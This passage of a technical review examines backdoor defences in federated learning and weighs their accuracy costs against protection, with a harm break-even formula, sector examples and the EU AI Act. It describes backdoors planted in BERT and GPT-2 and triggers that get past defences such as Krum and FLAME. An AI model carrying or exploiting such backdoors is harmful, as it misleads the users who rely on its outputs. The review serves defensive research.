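Keeping part of what attackers contribute can matter a great deal for rare classes. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests on MNIST, five of ten clients were attackers, and the honest clients lacked examples of the digits 7 to 9. A perfect filter that excluded all five attackers reduced attack success from 50.25% to 2.02%, but accuracy on those three digits was only 37.53%, compared with 90.07% for FedAvg. Better detection could not have prevented that loss, because the attackers held the data the model needed.

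The paper reports that DeTrigger detects backdoors up to 251 times faster than existing methods. That figure comes from a comparison with Neural Cleanse, which runs a slow search for triggers and was designed to check a single model. With 50 clients, DeTrigger took about 0.71 seconds per round, so Neural Cleanse would have taken about three minutes. DeTrigger is therefore fast for a method that reconstructs triggers, but the median and the trimmed mean were faster, at about 0.16 and 0.24 seconds. Its computation also grows with the number of classes, since the server looks for a possible trigger for every class in every client's model.

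Lee and colleagues report that DeTrigger reduced backdoor accuracy by up to 98.9% with little effect on main-task accuracy. It needs clean images that cover all the classes, which the server may not have, and protection was much weaker with one image than with ten. The researchers tested it only against patches pasted onto images. They discuss attackers who adapt to the method but did not test one.

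### FL-PLAS: keeping the last layers at home

A federation can avoid inspecting updates altogether by sharing less of the model. In *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), each client keeps its own classifier, the last part of the network, which turns image features into an answer. The server averages only the earlier layers.

A small experiment on MNIST supports this design. Zhang and colleagues combined the early layers of a poisoned model with a clean classifier, and the backdoor rate was 10%, the same as for a fully clean model. When they combined clean early layers with a poisoned classifier, the rate was 100%.

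They then made 90% of the clients malicious. The table gives average accuracy for the honest clients, then attack success rate.

| Test | No attack | FedAvg, attacked | FL-PLAS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 97% / – | 97% / 100% | 94% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 79% / – | 65% / 35% | 76% / 5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 48% / – | 34% / 49% | 47% / 1% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet, edge-case attack | 79% / – | 69% / 84% | 75% / 47% |

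Few defences work at all with so many attackers. But the edge-case attack still succeeded almost half of the time, and accuracy on MNIST was 3 points below FedAvg's. Zhang and colleagues explain that the classifier takes up two of the four layers in the small LeNet network, so clients share much less of what they learn.

The number of shared layers matters in larger networks too. On CIFAR-10, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised accuracy by 0.4 points and attack success from 10.9% to 36.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sharing more layers weakens the defence, but their table lists an attack success rate of zero for 13 layers. An operator would have to find a safe cut-off for each network without being able to measure attack success.

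FL-PLAS should work with secure aggregation because the server does no screening and needs only the average of the shared layers. It saves little communication, because the classifier makes up less than 0.4% of the parameters in the five larger networks the paper lists.

The federation gives up a complete shared model. In the ten-hospital example, the eight hospitals without cases of the rare disease would train their own classifiers without any examples of it. The shared layers might learn to detect signs of the disease, but those hospitals' classifiers would not learn to identify it. FL-PLAS's good average accuracy on non-IID data is therefore surprising. One possible reason is that the classifiers could already recognise every class at the start, since Zhang and colleagues mention pretrained models when they explain one of Krum's results.

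### TinyGuard has not faced a backdoor

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) reduces each update to a short statistical summary. The summary includes the update's length, each layer's share of that length, the proportion of values near zero and how much of the total change comes from the largest values. The server rejects clients whose summaries are far from the median. Computing a summary still requires reading the whole update, so the work grows with $Nd$, as it does for norm clipping.

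The tests covered random noise, reversed updates, enlarged updates and wrong labels, but not backdoors, which Mahdavi and colleagues name as a subject for future work. The tests therefore provide no backdoor success rate for judging the protection. An attacker planting a backdoor usually tries to send updates that look ordinary, so success against cruder attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop a backdoor.

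The accuracy figures also conflict. TinyGuard's accuracy on MNIST with 50 clients and reversed updates is 95.3% in the main results but 67.8% in a later test of its settings. The 67.8% figure is identical to the result for a different network on Fashion-MNIST, so the later test may not have used the model the paper describes. Mahdavi and colleagues write that TinyGuard performs identically to FedAvg when nobody attacks, but they give no table of attack-free accuracy.

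### Does the computing time matter?

The strongest evidence that lightweight defences give up protection comes from language models. *How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on BERT and GPT-2 Medium, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. Clipping and weak noise failed against most attacks. Multi-Krum and FLAME kept attack success below 10% for fixed triggers on BERT, and at 0% for rare-word triggers on GPT-2.

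That protection slowed aggregation. For GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, aggregation took 3.9 seconds with a clipping or noise defence, 27.03 seconds with one filter (evidently Multi-Krum) and 63.20 seconds with another, FLAME. Over 1,000 rounds, the first filter would add more than six hours. Both filters failed when the attackers used whole sentences as triggers, with attack success reaching 70% in under ten rounds. Kim and colleagues did not measure main-task accuracy, so their results show the trade-off between protection and time but not how the defences affect accuracy.

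They expect the overhead to grow exponentially for models with billions of parameters, but by their own formula, Multi-Krum's computation grows only in proportion to model size. For a model ten times as large, Multi-Krum would take about 270 seconds per round, still about seven times as long as clipping.

On small models the differences almost disappear. Dao and colleagues timed aggregation for 30 clients on handwritten characters:

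| Rule | Aggregation time | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.35 s | – |
| Median | 0.33 s | 20.7 points |
| Trimmed mean | 0.36 s | 4.0 points |
| Robust learning rate | 0.37 s | 46.9 points |
| RFA | 0.39 s | 5.9 points |
| Norm clipping | 0.40 s | 1.5 points |
| Krum | 0.44 s | 6.6 points |
| FoolsGold | 0.58 s | 64.6 points |

Krum added 0.09 seconds per round, or three minutes over 2,000 rounds. The median was the fastest rule but lost more than 20 points of accuracy, so you can't predict a rule's accuracy loss from its speed.

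In *When Does Trust Help?*, the October 2026 study of intrusion detection, scoring clients and refining the model took 7.7 to 9.8 seconds of server time. Whole runs with these defences lasted 237 to 329 seconds, so the overhead was about 3%. Most of the remaining time was spent on client training, which varied in length by more than the defence added. The test used only ten clients and a small network.

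These results are consistent once we account for model size and the number of clients. An extra minute on the server would matter little to ten hospitals that train for an hour between exchanges. But a server that compares every pair of updates makes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 phones, versus 45 for ten hospitals. Avoiding those comparisons could save a lot of time, especially with a large model.

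## How much accuracy can an application afford to lose?

It is easy to put a price on an extra minute of server time. A lost point of accuracy is harder to price, partly because its effect depends on how accurate the model already was. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the errors, from 10,000 to 20,000 in a million predictions. A fall from 75% to 74% also adds 10,000 errors, but the total grows by only 4%, from 250,000 to 260,000. If the model's accuracy is $A$ and the defence costs $c$, both written as fractions, the errors grow by a factor of

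$$1 + \frac{c}{1-A}$$

The relative increase in errors matters most when someone has to catch them. If a fall in accuracy added 10,000 errors a year, a laboratory with enough staff to correct 10,000 would need twice as many staff, but one that already corrects 250,000 would need only 4% more. If nobody catches the errors and each does the same harm, the fall is equally bad in both cases.

### Comparing the harm prevented with the harm added

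A defence is worth its accuracy cost if the triggered errors it prevents would have done more harm than the ordinary errors it adds:

$$p\,T\,(s_0 - s_1)\,h_T \;>\; N\,c\,h_O$$

The terms on the left describe the attack:

- $p$ is the probability that the model would contain a backdoor without the defence.
- $T$ is the number of triggered inputs a backdoored model would receive in a year.
- $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the attack success rates without and with the defence.
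- $h_T$ is the average harm of a triggered error.

On the right, $N$ is the number of predictions in a year, $c$ is the accuracy cost as a fraction, and $h_O$ is the average harm of an ordinary error. Both harms must be in the same unit, such as euros or days of illness.

In a hypothetical case, a model makes a million predictions a year, and a defence lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. There is a 5% chance that the model is backdoored, and a backdoored model would receive 100 triggered inputs. The defence cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 2%. It adds 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 ordinary errors and prevents an expected 0.05 × 100 × 0.93 = 4.65 triggered ones. The defence is worthwhile only if a triggered error is more than about 2,150 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

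The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the invented case | Errors added | Triggered errors prevented | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 4.65 | 2,150 |
| Defence costs 0.1 points | 1,000 | 4.65 | 215 |
| 1,000 triggered inputs | 10,000 | 46.5 | 215 |
| 0.1 points and 10,000 triggered inputs | 1,000 | 465 | 2.2 |
| The same, with a 50% chance of a backdoor | 1,000 | 4,650 | 0.2 |

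In the last row, the defence prevents more errors than it adds, so it is worth using even if triggered errors are no more harmful than ordinary ones.

The probability of a backdoor, $p$, is usually the hardest input to estimate, but an operator can instead calculate how high it must be to justify the defence. If a triggered error is 500 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the defence in the original case is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 21.5%. If it is only 100 times as harmful, the required probability is 108%, so the defence wouldn't be worthwhile even if the model were certain to contain a backdoor.

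The attack success rates should come from the attack the operator expects, measured at the end of training. In BackFed, Krum nearly eliminated a fixed-pattern backdoor but did nothing against an optimised trigger, so its benefit in the formula would be close to zero if attackers used one. Protection can also fade during training. When *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Multi-Krum against clients that deliberately swapped labels, the defence worked for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average.

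If the model still gives a wrong answer when the defence blocks a trigger, the defence has prevented only the difference in harm between that error and the one the attacker intended. The accuracy loss is also uncertain. If a measured loss of one point could be off by two points in either direction, the defence might add 30,000 errors per million predictions each year, or none.

### When overall accuracy misleads

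The formula gives all ordinary errors the same weight, but a missed heart problem is usually worse than a false alarm. A defence could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while replacing false alarms with missed cases.

Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, although the cause was federated training, not a defence. They trained a simple classifier to spot abnormal behaviour in connected industrial and medical devices, and compared undefended FedAvg with a centralised model trained on the pooled data. The last row of the table was calculated by applying their error rates to a setting where anomalies are rare.

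| Measure | Centralised | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies caught (recall) | 15,319 of 15,420 (0.993) | 8,174 of 15,420 (0.530) |
| False alarms | 484 of 7,278 | 14 of 7,278 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy on the test set | 97.4% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy if 1% of cases were anomalies | 93.4% | 99.3% |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. It measures only the ranking. If every anomaly scores 0.4 and every normal case 0.1, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a system that raises an alarm at 0.5 will miss every anomaly. Similarly, the federated model ranked cases as well as the centralised one but scored many anomalies below the threshold of 0.5.

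The problem showed up in overall accuracy here only because two thirds of the test cases were anomalies. In most monitoring systems, anomalies are rare. With 100 anomalies in 10,000 cases, the federated model would miss 47 of them and raise 19 false alarms, while the centralised model would miss about one and raise 658. The federated model's accuracy would be almost six points higher, but even a model that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

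The low scores were due to poor calibration. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, about 80% of the cases it gives a 0.8 probability of being anomalies are anomalies. The average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 0.008 for the centralised model and 0.312 for the federated one. On medical devices alone, the federated model's gap was 0.657 and its recall was only 0.290.

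An operator can often correct such a shift without retraining. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues used Platt scaling, which multiplies the scores by one fitted number and adds another. On medical devices, this raised recall from 0.290 to 0.990 and cut missed anomalies from 6,753 to 98.

That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of the medical test cases were anomalies and a model could do well by flagging nearly everything. The paper's balanced accuracy, which averages performance on anomalies and normal cases, implies that the model wrongly flagged about 78% of the normal medical cases. A similar calculation gives nearly 90% for the centralised model. The AUC was 0.995 overall but only 0.940 for medical devices.

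A well-calibrated model lets the operator choose a threshold to suit the harm. If a missed anomaly costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an anomaly exceeds

$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the decision threshold should be 0.01 instead of 0.5. A defence could also shift a model's scores, so an operator should recalibrate the defended model and reset its threshold before measuring the accuracy loss. Otherwise, the operator could mistake the effect of a badly placed threshold for damage to what the model learned.

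The measured loss also depends on which round is used for the comparison. The federated model's recall was 0.993 in round 4, 0.836 in round 18, 0.373 in round 19 and 0.530 in round 20, the last. A single comparison at the end of training can therefore give a very poor estimate of any loss, including one caused by a defence.

### Medical imaging

An ordinary error in diagnostic imaging may delay treatment or lead to an unnecessary biopsy, although a doctor who also examines the scan can catch some of these errors. An error triggered by a backdoor may harm an individual patient to a similar degree, but an attacker can choose which patients it affects.

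*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) describes compromised hospital machines, including imaging workstations and computers used for remote consultations, as an increasingly realistic threat. An attacker who controls such a machine could poison its training data and perhaps add a trigger to later scans, but might find it easier to alter a report directly. A backdoor would be more useful for affecting other hospitals, especially if the trigger were a rare feature that already occurs in some scans.

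Experiments that subtly alter medical images at the time of diagnosis don't measure the accuracy cost of a backdoor defence, because backdoors are planted during training. Results on everyday photographs are a poor substitute because diseases are often rare. A hospital consortium would need to measure recall for each disease at each hospital, with and without the defence.

### Radiotherapy planning

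Radiotherapy planning provides a direct measurement of the accuracy lost to a defence, although not in percentage points. Doctors normally use a CT scan to calculate the radiation dose, but a model that turns an MRI scan into a synthetic CT image can spare the patient that scan. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, trained such a model at four centres and also tested it at a fifth.

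They measured the average error in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, on which water is 0 and air is about −1,000. With no attacker, the errors were as follows:

| Centre | FedAvg | Median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0 HU | 89.2 HU | +2.2 |
| B | 118.8 HU | 108.6 HU | −10.2 |
| C | 95.0 HU | 98.1 HU | +3.1 |
| D | 69.4 HU | 74.1 HU | +4.7 |
| E (not in training) | 107.1 HU | 108.6 HU | +1.5 |

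The average over the five centres hardly changed, but the median made the images slightly worse at four of them and better at one. These differences could be due to chance, because each training centre had only about three to six test patients. Secure aggregation should barely affect the average, yet the error at centre A was 92.9 HU without it and 87.0 HU with it, which gives an idea of the normal variation.

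The median probably reduced accuracy so little because there were only four clients. The median of four numbers is the mean of the middle two, so it still uses half of the values for each parameter.

Raggio and colleagues tested the median against clients that added noise to their training images, not against a backdoor. When centre D's data were pure noise, errors at the other centres rose above 740 HU with FedAvg but stayed between 85 and 131 HU with the median. With only 10% noise, the median had no consistent advantage over FedAvg.

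Small errors are a particular concern in synthetic scans because they are harder to see than a wrong diagnosis. A scan can look anatomically normal and still have slightly wrong values. Raggio and colleagues warn that routine checks may miss such distortions, which would then affect the dose calculation. They didn't calculate doses, so it is unclear whether an extra 4.7 HU at centre D would matter to a patient. A backdoor that shifted the values in one region would be equally hard to see, but they didn't try to plant one.

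### Network security

In network security, attackers are always present and send much of the data the model receives. They can include a trigger in their own traffic, so both $p$ and $T$ are likely to be higher than in a hospital.

In *Cerberus*, Naseri, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on about 35 million security events from 5,419 organisations to predict which of 1,465 event types will come next. Accuracy was 85% with pooled data and 78% with undefended FedAvg. An ordinary error may waste an analyst's time or leave an organisation unprepared for the next step of an intrusion. Naseri and colleagues argue that the system tolerates errors fairly well because analysts use it to study how attacks unfold as well as to block them.

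They then made 1% of the organisations malicious and tested seven defences. DnC removes updates that stand out along the main direction in which updates differ. Client-level privacy clips updates and adds noise to give each organisation a formal privacy guarantee.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 94% |
| Krum | 67% | 71% |
| FLTrust | 67% | 66% |
| Trimmed mean | 65% | 68% |
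| DnC | 64% | 69% |
| Norm clipping | 63% | 57% |
| Weak differential privacy | 59% | 54% |
| Client-level privacy | 55% | 43% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 18 points with every defence, and the attack still succeeded 43% of the time against the strongest one. Naseri and colleagues measured these losses under attack and didn't report the defended systems' accuracy without an attacker.

The figures can still be used in the decision rule as a rough guide. The trigger in this test was a very common event, so this example assumes that it appears in one prediction in ten and that the chance of a backdoor is 5%. Per million predictions, FLTrust would add 60,000 errors and prevent 1,400 triggered ones. It would be worthwhile if a triggered error were more than 43 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Switching from FLTrust to client-level privacy would add another 120,000 errors and prevent another 1,150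 triggered ones, so the switch would be worthwhile only if a triggered error were more than about 104 times as harmful.

### Power grids

Grid operators use classifiers to recognise disturbances such as voltage dips and spikes, and may respond by adjusting the voltage or starting backup systems. A missed disturbance can damage equipment or interrupt a critical service. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort signals into 17 classes. Accuracy was 97% with centralised training and 96% with federated training, so the error rate rose by a third, from 3% to 4%.

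The reported false alarm rate rose much more, from 0.19% to 4%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. With 17 equally common classes, an overall error rate of 3% corresponds to an average false alarm rate of 0.19% per class, which matches the centralised figure. An error rate of 4% would correspond to 0.25% per class. The reported 4% equals the federated model's overall error rate, so much of the apparent rise could come from a change of definition. If the two figures are comparable, a million normal signals would produce 40,000 false alarms instead of 1,900.

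Triggers are technically feasible in this setting. Alsabaan and colleagues cite an attack that hid triggers in power signals and fooled several disturbance classifiers more than 99% of the time. An attacker would need to influence training and feed a signal into the grid's sensors, which is harder than sending network traffic. The potential harm is large enough that even a low probability of attack could justify a defence. Alsabaan and colleagues' own defence was designed for participants that corrupt their data or labels to lower accuracy or hide certain disturbances, so its success doesn't show how well it would protect against triggers.

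### Traffic signs

For traffic signs, the available comparison comes from BackDFL, where FLAME lowered the worst-off client's accuracy under attack from 94.7% to 93.5%, increasing that client's errors by 23%. The accuracy loss without an attack is unknown.

A car's cameras usually capture the same sign in many frames, and the car may also have a map, so it can often correct an isolated misreading. A sticker on the sign appears in every frame, which makes a triggered error harder to correct. Putting up a sticker also takes little skill once the backdoor is in the model, and one sticker can affect every car that passes.

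Even so, the number of ordinary predictions is very large. Suppose a fleet reads a billion signs a year and 1,000 of its cars pass one altered sign every day. With a 5% chance of a backdoor and the same attack success rates as in the first invented case, a defence that lowers accuracy by one percentage point adds 10 million misreadings and prevents about 17,000 triggered ones. The break-even ratio is about 590. If most ordinary misreadings are harmless and a missed stop sign can kill someone, the true ratio of harms could easily be higher. But someone would probably remove the sticker after the first few incidents, which would leave fewer triggered misreadings to prevent and so raise the break-even ratio.

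### Keyboard prediction

Next-word prediction has low accuracy even when it works well, about 19% in the early test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The median-based rule they tried increased errors by only 4% but reduced correct suggestions by 16%. The fall in correct suggestions is the better measure here, because users benefit from correct suggestions and a wrong one does almost no harm. Another defence, FLAME, reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points on Reddit comments in its developers' test.

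A triggered error could be more serious than a useless suggestion. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) mentions language models that misstate particular facts, attach negative sentiment to certain groups, or insert advertising and spam after key phrases. If the trigger phrase is common, millions of people could see such a suggestion.

Getting the backdoor into the model is difficult because the server rarely selects any given phone. Wen and colleagues simulated the attack with 2,000 users and an attacker who took part in 50 randomly chosen rounds. Despite norm clipping, the model predicted the attacker's word about 31% of the time, on average, after the attack ended. A real keyboard has far more users, which should weaken the attack.

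### Is a small loss a fair price?

Zhao and colleagues, who developed ProtegoFed, argue that losing less than a percentage point of accuracy is acceptable given the danger of a backdoor. On their four question-answering data sets, the loss increased the number of errors by only 1% to 3.4%, because the models were already wrong at least a quarter of the time. The same 0.9-point loss would increase the errors of the 96%-accurate grid classifier by more than a fifth. Their conclusion is reasonable for question answering, but it may not hold for other applications because they don't estimate the harm from the extra errors or from a backdoor.

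Wen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industrial systems had not adopted strong defences such as Krum and the median because of their effect on accuracy. Industry mostly relied on norm clipping instead. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median worked well against backdoors but noticeably lowered main-task accuracy. The trimmed mean lowered it less but did not stop the attack.

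They cite no survey of companies to support this explanation, and accuracy may not have been the only obstacle, since Krum doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Despite the loss of accuracy, they argue that companies should use strong defences more and choose their own balance between accuracy and protection.

Newer defences such as FeRA and ProtegoFed reduced accuracy by less than a point in their developers' attack-free tests, which weakens the objection if the results hold up in real systems. Google reported in 2023 that it had used clipping and noise to give all of Gboard's neural networks for next-word prediction formal privacy guarantees. At least one large company has therefore accepted a method that usually reduces accuracy, although its aim was privacy. It is much less clear whether companies now also filter clients or use the median.

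### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum loss for a defence. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. A provider that ships a defended model would therefore need to report that model's accuracy, not that of the undefended FedAvg model.

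The same article requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components. A provider can't simply choose accuracy over security, or the reverse, but the law doesn't specify how to balance them. A provider could justify its choice by documenting a calculation of the harms from lower accuracy and from weaker security.

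Under the 2024 text, the Article 15 requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and safety components in the management of road traffic and the electricity supply. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, and keyboard prediction is not on the high-risk list. Cars come under separate vehicle-safety law, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's sign reader.

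The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set a starting date of August 2026 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current version of the Act before relying on either set of dates.
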